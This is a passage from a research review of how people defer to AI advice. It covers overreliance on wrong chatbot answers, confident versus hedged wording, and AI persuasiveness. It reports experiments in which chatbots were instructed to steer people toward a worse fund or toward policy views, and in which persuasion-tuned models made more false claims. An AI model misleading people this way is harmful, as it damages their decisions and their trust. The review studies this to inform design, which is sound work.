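| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
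| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the chatbot after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The figure of 79.8% is striking, but it covers only the puzzles on which people had chosen to ask. To find how often people followed the chatbot across all the puzzles it got wrong, we have to multiply by how often they opened the chat:

$$0.528 \times 0.798 \approx 0.42$$

Shaw and Nave's participants asked for and accepted a wrong answer about 42% of the time, well above the 8.8% to 26.5% that Liel and Zalmanson found. But Liel and Zalmanson's workers could see the right answer for themselves, whereas the wrong answer already looked right to many of Shaw and Nave's participants.

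The 42% rate of following the chatbot's mistakes overstates the harm, because many people would probably have made the same mistakes without it. People without the chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and the puzzles are designed so that the usual mistake is the one the chatbot gave. People with a wrong chatbot got 68.5% wrong, a net harm of about 14 percentage points. This suggests that only about one in three of the people who followed the chatbot's mistake would otherwise have been right. The traditional rule for scoring overreliance would count all 42%. The stricter rule from 2023 requires each person's first answer, which Shaw and Nave did not collect, so the net harm can be estimated only by comparing the groups.

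A right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points, more than a wrong answer lowered it. Assuming people used the chatbot the same way regardless of its accuracy, they would have done better with it than without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is so low because people were bad at the puzzles. On questions that nearly everyone can answer alone, wrong answers from a chatbot could mislead many more people who would otherwise have been right, while few people would need its right answers.

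Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopted an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show adoption more clearly than a lack of scrutiny. Pooling all the experiments, they classed 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender, only because the person gave the chatbot's answer. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count. This could easily happen with puzzles that fool many people even without a chatbot.

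Some of their other results do support the idea that scrutiny matters. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed the wrong answers less often in the first experiment, and people who said they trusted AI followed them more often. Those who trusted AI also opened the chat more often, so they saw more of its mistakes.

### Haste, money and feedback

Time pressure did not clearly make people more likely to follow a wrong chatbot in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which gave 485 people either 30 seconds per puzzle or as long as they wanted. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

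In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who opened the chat, those given these incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without them. They also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of everything it produced.

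Even so, most of the people who consulted a wrong chatbot still followed it, and the harm did not clearly shrink:

| | Correct with no chatbot | Correct with a wrong chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

Reward and feedback helped people whose chatbot was wrong, but they helped people working alone at least as much. The harm from wrong advice appeared to grow, but this could be due to chance, since each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, the table shows that a higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that wrong advice lowers accuracy by less. Part of the extra rejection may have come from people who could now solve more of the puzzles.

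Because the same people received both the reward and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them worked. Feedback seems more likely to have improved discrimination, since it gave people direct evidence that the chatbot made mistakes. Feedback is also harder than a reward to provide outside a laboratory. For example, a gardener who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about how deep to plant bulbs in November won't find out until spring, and may then blame the weather rather than the advice.

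### Trained doctors

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether people who know the subject and have studied AI's weaknesses would catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran between June and August 2025. All 44 participants were qualified doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in judging its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and ordinary medical references. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

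Doctors offered flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors offered the original ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Those offered flawed advice also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often (76.1% against 90.5%). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups looked at the AI's advice, although doing so was optional.

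If the scores are averages over all six patients, the loss on the three patients with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI. Good advice may partly explain why the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, so some of the 14-point gap may be help the other doctors missed rather than harm they suffered. The choice of comparison group made a large difference in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where accuracy with a wrong chatbot was 39.5 points lower than with a right one, but only 14.3 points lower than with no chatbot.

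The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor took it. The course may have prevented many errors, though not all.

### Do people become surer of themselves?

A wrong answer does more harm if it also makes people stop doubting it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles. People who encountered more of its mistakes were not reliably less confident.

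Some of the extra confidence was justified. Averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, roughly 5 points more than people without it. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, so people with the chatbot were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people without it.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after every puzzle. Confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't. People were more likely to be right when they were more confident, but their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

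People can be sure of an answer without being sure of their own ability. A gardener may feel certain about a planting date because a chatbot gave it, and still doubt their gardening skill. Colombatto and colleagues asked about ability more directly, by having people rate their confidence in planning an event before and after they planned it. They conclude from their second experiment that receiving AI advice increases people's confidence in themselves.

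The evidence for that conclusion is thin. On average, people who received advice ended up no more confident in themselves than people who didn't. The groups differed only in how closely the second rating followed the first, and that difference barely reached statistical significance. The pattern implies that advice slightly raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and slightly lowered the confidence of people who started out sure. Any effect was also temporary. When everyone planned a final event without help, those who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves than the others.

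Advice raised people's confidence in the AI. People who copied more of the advice also became more confident in both the AI and themselves, but they chose how much to copy, so the copying may not have caused the change. In the first experiment, where people could choose whether to ask for advice, self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. These experiments give good evidence that an AI can make people too sure of particular answers, but little evidence that it inflates their opinion of their own abilities.

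### Would people have followed a person who was wrong?

People who accept a chatbot's wrong answer might have accepted the same answer from a person. To test this, a study needs a second group that gets the same wrong answer from a person.

Shaw and Nave and the trial in Pakistan did not have such a group, but Liel and Zalmanson and Bogert and colleagues did. In the two studies that did, wrong advice had more influence when it was attributed to a machine, but the label accounted for only part of the advice's total effect.

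Medical advice gives a different result, at least when people only rate it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them too. Four physicians judged 44% of the AI's answers to be of low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them:

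| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the small differences could be due to chance. This can't have been deference to AI, because nobody knew which answers came from an AI. In another experiment, people who tried to tell the AI's answers from the doctors' did no better than guessing. People apparently accepted the inaccurate answers because they didn't know enough to see what was wrong with them.

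Shekar and colleagues then showed 100 more people the same kinds of answers under one of three labels: a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants rated accurate AI answers as more trustworthy when they were labeled as a doctor's. The label made no detectable difference to trust in inaccurate AI answers, but with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might check answers more carefully or be too worried to check them.

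### Bad advice from a chatbot, an amateur and a professional

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) includes the missing human group, for a decision that affected people's pay. In April and May 2026, participants in the online experiment had 100 units of play money in each of six periods to put towards a savings plan. They first chose how much to invest each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

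Because both funds grew at the same rate, one of them was always better, whatever the market did. For someone who invests *x* units each period, the final values are proportional to

$$\text{A: } 0.91\,(x-2) \qquad \text{B: } 0.97\,(x-6)$$

Fund A is better up to 66 units and Fund B from 67. With 50 units, for example, the values are 43.7 for A and 42.7 for B. With 100 units, they are 89.2 and 91.2. The choice had a right answer that most people would struggle to work out, though the difference in value between the funds was often small.

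Some participants chose alone. Others first discussed the choice with a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one fund, picked at random. Others discussed it with a human who would earn £2.50 if they chose a particular fund, also picked at random. Most of these human advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers. This is the share of people who chose the better fund:

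| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 88.6% | 34.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. That share fell by 29 percentage points when a chatbot promoted the worse fund, by 25 when professional advisers did, and by 15 when lay advisers did. So most people who were misled by the chatbot might also have been misled by a professional with something to gain.

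The chatbot's lead over lay advisers is well supported. Its lead over professionals when promoting the worse fund is less than 4 points and could easily be due to chance, because only 200 people received professional advice. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional, so it is still unclear how chatbots compare with professionals.

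Warning people about motives made little difference. Half of the chatbot users heard that their bank had provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of the users who heard this warning chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who heard nothing about a bank. People with human advisers also knew about the bonus, so the fairest comparison is with the bank's chatbot. When promoting the worse fund, it was still 13.6 percentage points more persuasive than the lay advisers.

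The results also confirm that wrong advice does the most harm when people would otherwise choose well. Among those who had invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, perhaps because many picked the lower percentage fee. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, 47.9% chose the better one, a drop of 40 percentage points. Among those who had invested less, 28.1% chose the better fund without advice and 18.9% did with the same chatbot, a drop of 9 points. Participants had chosen how much to invest, and the two groups differed in other ways, such as financial literacy, but the second group had fewer right choices for the advice to change.

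One way to allow for this is to divide the loss by the share of people who were right without advice. By that measure, wrong advice from the chatbot reduced the number of right choices by 45% in the Bayreuth experiment, compared with 40% for professionals and 23% for lay advisers. The figure for Shaw and Nave's first experiment is lower, at 31%, partly because their participants ignored the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, whereas everyone who had an adviser in the Bayreuth experiment had to send at least one message.

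Greubel and colleagues compared chatbot and human advice that differed in wording as well as source. The chatbot could identify the better fund 99% of the time when asked, so it could interpret the fees correctly, while some lay advisers may have been as confused as the people they advised. The chatbot's advantage could therefore come from what people believe about AI, from better arguments, or from both.

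## Does a confident tone make people follow?

The chatbot that Greubel and colleagues tested may have had more influence than the lay advisers partly because it sounded more confident. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers need to compare advisers who give the same answer and differ only in how sure they sound. Psychologists studied confident human advisers long before chatbots existed.

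### Confident people

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right about more of the stocks. Price and Stone explain this with a confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

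People probably don't follow confident advisers just out of laziness, since the third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard liked the overconfident adviser more. Following confidence also works well when advisers are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. For example, a neighbour who is sure that tulips should be planted in November may well have planted more of them than one who is unsure.

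People can turn against a confident speaker who makes a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first of their two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read a transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one, but less credible when the transcript showed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half.

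In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first, they believed the confident one. Then they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and the unconfident one became more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, conclude that people assume confidence is justified until they get evidence about how well it matches accuracy. People seem to learn to use that evidence as they get older. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds considered an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults judged informants less favorably when their confidence didn't match their accuracy.

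### When nobody learns who was right

The witnesses lost credibility because readers found out about their mistakes. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when people don't find out. They asked 377 participants, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five people from photographs, with a chance of a prize for accuracy. After each first estimate, an adviser gave a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to contain the true weight. Confident advisers were about 95% sure and unconfident ones about 30% sure. In both groups, some advisers were always right and others were always wrong.

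Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never did, and some could pay for the information with a lottery ticket. This was the average weight on advice:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, confidence added 0.33 to the weight, and accuracy made no difference. Participants gave the same accuracy rating, 3.2 out of 5, to advisers who were always right and advisers who were always wrong. With free feedback, the effect of confidence was small enough to be due to chance.

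Without feedback, confidence had about three times the largest effect that Bogert and colleagues found for labelling advice as an algorithm's. But the contrast between 95% and 30% was extreme, and participants had heard that the advisers had seen full-length photographs, which gave them a reason to listen. Still, an AI that sounds much surer than the people it competes with could gain far more influence from its tone than from being an AI.

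Confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. Those who could buy feedback bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs when the adviser was unconfident, but for only 0.63 when the adviser was confident. People are therefore less likely to discover that an adviser is overconfident.

Even when people learn that an adviser was wrong, overconfidence may lower their opinion of the adviser more than it reduces how much they follow the advice. In an earlier experiment by Sah and colleagues, 184 participants always received feedback. They rated wrong advisers as less credible if the advisers had been confident (2.23 out of 5) than if they had been unconfident (2.84), but confidence had no reliable effect on how far participants moved towards the advice. After seeing an adviser miss by 20 to 40 pounds five times in a row, participants still moved 54% of the way towards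 that adviser's next suggestions.

### Hedges and plain statements

An AI can express confidence with a number or with words such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure", but chatbots usually just state the answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine models ordinary exam questions in 2023, and no more than about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

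Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". The researchers left out the city's name, so participants had only the wording to guide them when they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and about as often when the reply opened with a plain "The answer is". When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

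A plain answer may seem even more certain from a chatbot than from a neighbour, since Colombatto and Fleming found that people think machines are more confident than equally accurate humans. But the 90% figures probably exaggerate the effect of hedging, because Zhou and colleagues' participants lost nothing by looking up an answer, whereas a gardener who doubts a chatbot has to spend time finding a better source.

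The same words can also have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, half in English and half in the other language. They also had GPT-4o answer exam questions in each language and say how sure it was, then counted how many of its most confident answers were wrong:

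| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident opening | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both (the product of the two) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues use the last row to measure the risk of overreliance. By that measure, a confident answer in Japanese is almost 1.6 times as risky as one in English. But GPT-4o gave fewer confident answers in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were hedges, so the risk per question may differ less. Hedging doesn't remove the risk, though, because the same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, which may be why a hedge from an AI worried them less.

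### Does doubt make people more accurate?

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on complete answers in an experiment with 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw responses from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw only responses without hedges. For the other two, half of the responses contained a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and in general terms for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems").

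First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure," made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to agree with them, and people's own answers became more accurate. General hedges, such as "there is uncertainty," had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance. Readers may take the first-person wording to mean that another source could know better, and the general wording to mean that nobody knows.

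Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong. Relying less on the AI could still make people more accurate, because it was right on only half of the yes/no questions. That is no better than a coin toss, and almost any other source would improve on it. An exploratory analysis suggests that the gain in accuracy came from people following fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, random hedges would mostly have cast doubt on right answers and might have made people less accurate.

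Hedges should be more useful when they reflect a model's chance of being right. Language models assign a probability to each answer, which users normally don't see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these probabilities with people's impressions in experiments with 301 participants. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, GPT-3.5 had given the right one a higher probability about 75% of the time. People who read the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right rated the right one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for two other models were similar.

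In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. GPT-3.5's short explanations had a median of 34 words and its long ones 115. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation sounded surer or was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

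Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. People were better at judging which of the AI's answers were right in these cases, but they were no more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

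Participants in this experiment could tell when to doubt the AI but had no better answer to use instead. Kim and colleagues' participants could look elsewhere, which is probably why doubt helped them. The gardener can too, with three neighbours to ask if the chatbot hedges about when to plant tulips.

People don't always trust a language model less when it expresses more doubt. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee in which people trusted one more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

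### Can people tell when an AI is overconfident?

A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but it can be just as misleading. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the confidence score shown with its suggestions averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group:

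| | Score too low (60%) | Score accurate (70%) | Score too high (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People adopted the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy rose after the advice by | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| People who noticed the score was wrong | 29% | – | 26% |

Raising the AI's average confidence score from 60% to 80% increased adoption of its advice by 29 percentage points, although the AI was no more accurate. People rejected too many correct suggestions when the scores were too low and accepted too many wrong ones when they were too high. Either error reduced the benefit of the advice by roughly 40 to 45%.

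Most participants thought the scores were about right. They could hardly have known better, because nobody told them whether the AI's suggestions were correct. Even with that information, a difference of 10 points is hard to spot. Someone who saw the right answer every time would need about 84 questions before an actual accuracy of 70% differed from a claimed 80% by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance:

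$$n = \frac{2^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1^2} = 84$$

In a practice round, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether each suggestion was right, showed them a summary of the AI's performance and stated whether its confidence was too high or too low. About three-quarters then described the AI's calibration correctly. People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not improve. They seem to have lost trust in the AI's predictions altogether, rather than adjusting for its overconfidence by, for example, reading a score of 80% as 70%.

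An AI's overconfidence can also affect people after the overconfidence ends. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues asked people 50 questions about capitals and gave feedback after each one. Participants gained a point for relying on the AI when it was right, lost a point for relying on it when it was wrong, and got nothing for looking up the answer. When the AI sounded certain only if it was right and hedged only if it was wrong, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

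The AI gave a different group five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. People made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the next 30, when the wording was reliable again. They also began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. A third group saw five hedged answers that were right, and later recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may do worse.

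A much larger recent experiment found weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label or a percentage, some saw information about its sources, and some saw neither. This information had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, and people were sceptical of the medical answers with or without the added information.

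Warren and colleagues measured opinions and Li and colleagues measured choices, which confidence may affect differently. When people in the 2013 weight-guessing experiment got no feedback, confidence raised advisers' credibility by only 0.34 points on a five-point scale but increased the influence of their advice by more than half. A small change in people's opinion of a chatbot could therefore accompany a larger change in how much they follow its advice.

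People also interpret confidence scores differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. The same reasoning may have kept people from buying feedback on confident advisers.

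An AI's confidence also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain.

### A confident AI against several people

None of these experiments tested a confident AI against a group of people who disagreed with it. Asch varied the size of the majority, Zhong and colleagues varied the advisers' accuracy, and Li and colleagues varied an AI's stated confidence. Researchers would have to vary both the AI's confidence and the number of people who disagree with it in the same experiment to find out how many people a confident AI outweighs.

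In one possible experiment, participants would answer a hard question with two options, see an AI's answer and those of zero, one, three or six people who all disagree with it, then answer again. The AI would hedge, answer plainly or say it was certain, and its accuracy would be the same in each case. Half the participants would learn the right answer after each question and half would not, because Sah and colleagues found that feedback largely removes the advantage of confidence. To test whether confidence helps an AI more than it helps a human, a comparison group would see the AI's answers in the same words but attributed to a person.

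The log-odds rule predicts when people should follow the AI. Suppose participants take "I'm certain" to mean a 90% chance of being right and "I'm not sure" to mean 60%, and think that they and the other people are each right 65% of the time. When the AI contradicts a participant's first answer, the participant's own opinion counts against it. An AI that says it is certain scores 2.20, which is more than the participant and one other person combined (1.24) but less than the participant and three others (2.48). An AI that says it is not sure scores 0.41, which is less than the participant's own 0.62, so it should never change anyone's mind.

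If group size matters as little here as it did in Mannes's experiments, many participants would side with a confident AI against six people almost as often as against one. The AI's tone would then matter more than the number of people who disagreed with it.

If each person answered one question, such an experiment would need nearly 400 people for each combination of wording and group size to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who side with the AI. It should also show each group member's answer separately, since people respond less sensibly to percentages. Some sessions could use a live video call, as Venerina and colleagues did, and then ask for a private answer to see whether people who side with the group aloud still believe the AI.

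## Do fluent wording, reasons and personal fit add to deference?

When the gardener asks a chatbot how many tulip bulbs a bed needs, it usually replies with a tidy, friendly paragraph that gives a number, explains the spacing and may mention the clay soil the gardener complained about last week. Any of these features could make people follow the answer. Real replies combine them, so experimenters have to change one at a time to find out which ones matter.

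Reasons also make it harder to distinguish deference from persuasion. The gardener is persuaded if they buy 200 bulbs because the explanation of the spacing makes sense, but defers if they skim the explanation and buy 200 because the chatbot said so. Experiments on conversations with chatbots usually measure how far opinions move, which doesn't separate the two.

### Easy reading

Processing fluency is how easily people take in information. People are somewhat more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read or already familiar. Chatbots write smoothly about almost anything, so their wrong answers read as easily as their right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that people who lack the time or knowledge to judge an explanation fall back on superficial cues such as fluency.

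A direct test would give people the same answer and reasons in smooth and in clumsy wording. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which people debated online against either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as the human debaters, even though the humans' text was easier to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Short words and sentences therefore can't explain GPT-4's influence. But the formula doesn't measure grammar or organisation, where a chatbot is more likely to have an advantage over someone typing under a time limit.

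### Reasons and sources

Explanations have had a direct test. In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half of the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. This is how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

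| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Many people would have given the wrong answer without Theta, so these rates overstate deference. The differences within each row are more informative because only the format changed.

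An explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation.

Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may already have been more careful. The links were real and relevant, and broken or invented ones would presumably help less.

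Whether an explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people already have the sources, the AI is right with probability *p*, and they respond to it as they did to Theta. Adding an explanation then makes them more accurate if

$$79.9p + 23.1(1-p) > 73.4p + 31.8(1-p)$$

This is true when *p* is above about 0.57, so explanations would help people who use a reasonably accurate chatbot, even though the explanations also make its mistakes more convincing.

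Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people were less likely to accept those answers. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the gap.

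Reasons seem to matter less for everyday moral dilemmas. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants discussed such dilemmas with a language model that gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. In another of their studies, neither the model's past performance nor people's trust in it affected how much it persuaded them. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and defer if it seems good enough.

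If people accept advice just as often without good reasons as with them, they may be deferring, or they may be supplying the reasons themselves. Someone who hears "tell your friend the truth" can easily think of reasons to do so.

This could also explain why Venerina and colleagues' AI seemed to move people further when it gave reasons. The AI recommended answers to moral dilemmas that most people would reject, so participants were unlikely to have thought of an argument for them. Theta's participants also had little knowledge of their own to draw on. Reasons may therefore matter most when an answer is surprising or unfamiliar, although none of these experiments varied how surprising or unfamiliar the answers were.

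### The number of claims

A chatbot can give far more reasons in a few minutes than a person can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

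Randomly chosen online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they moved opinions by 9.7 points. The AI moved opinions by 4.1 points more than the coached debaters. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply.

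The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' original length and speed, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of less than 2 points either way). The limited AI presumably still wrote smoothly, so this is some evidence that fluency gave the AI no advantage over people who argue well. Fluency may have helped against the online workers, whose effect was about 5 points smaller, but the AI may also have chosen better arguments.

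The limits cut the number of factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

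A confident tone doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not shrink its advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. That would be close to deference, and it would fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people trusted longer explanations more but were no better at judging them.

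Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that changed the models' instructions directly. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to draw out their own experiences moved opinions less than the basic instruction to persuade.

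The emphasis on facts also made some models less accurate. Fact-checking rated 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The models probably made more false claims because they made so many claims, and the false ones probably weren't what made them more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

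### A friendly manner and an air of objectivity

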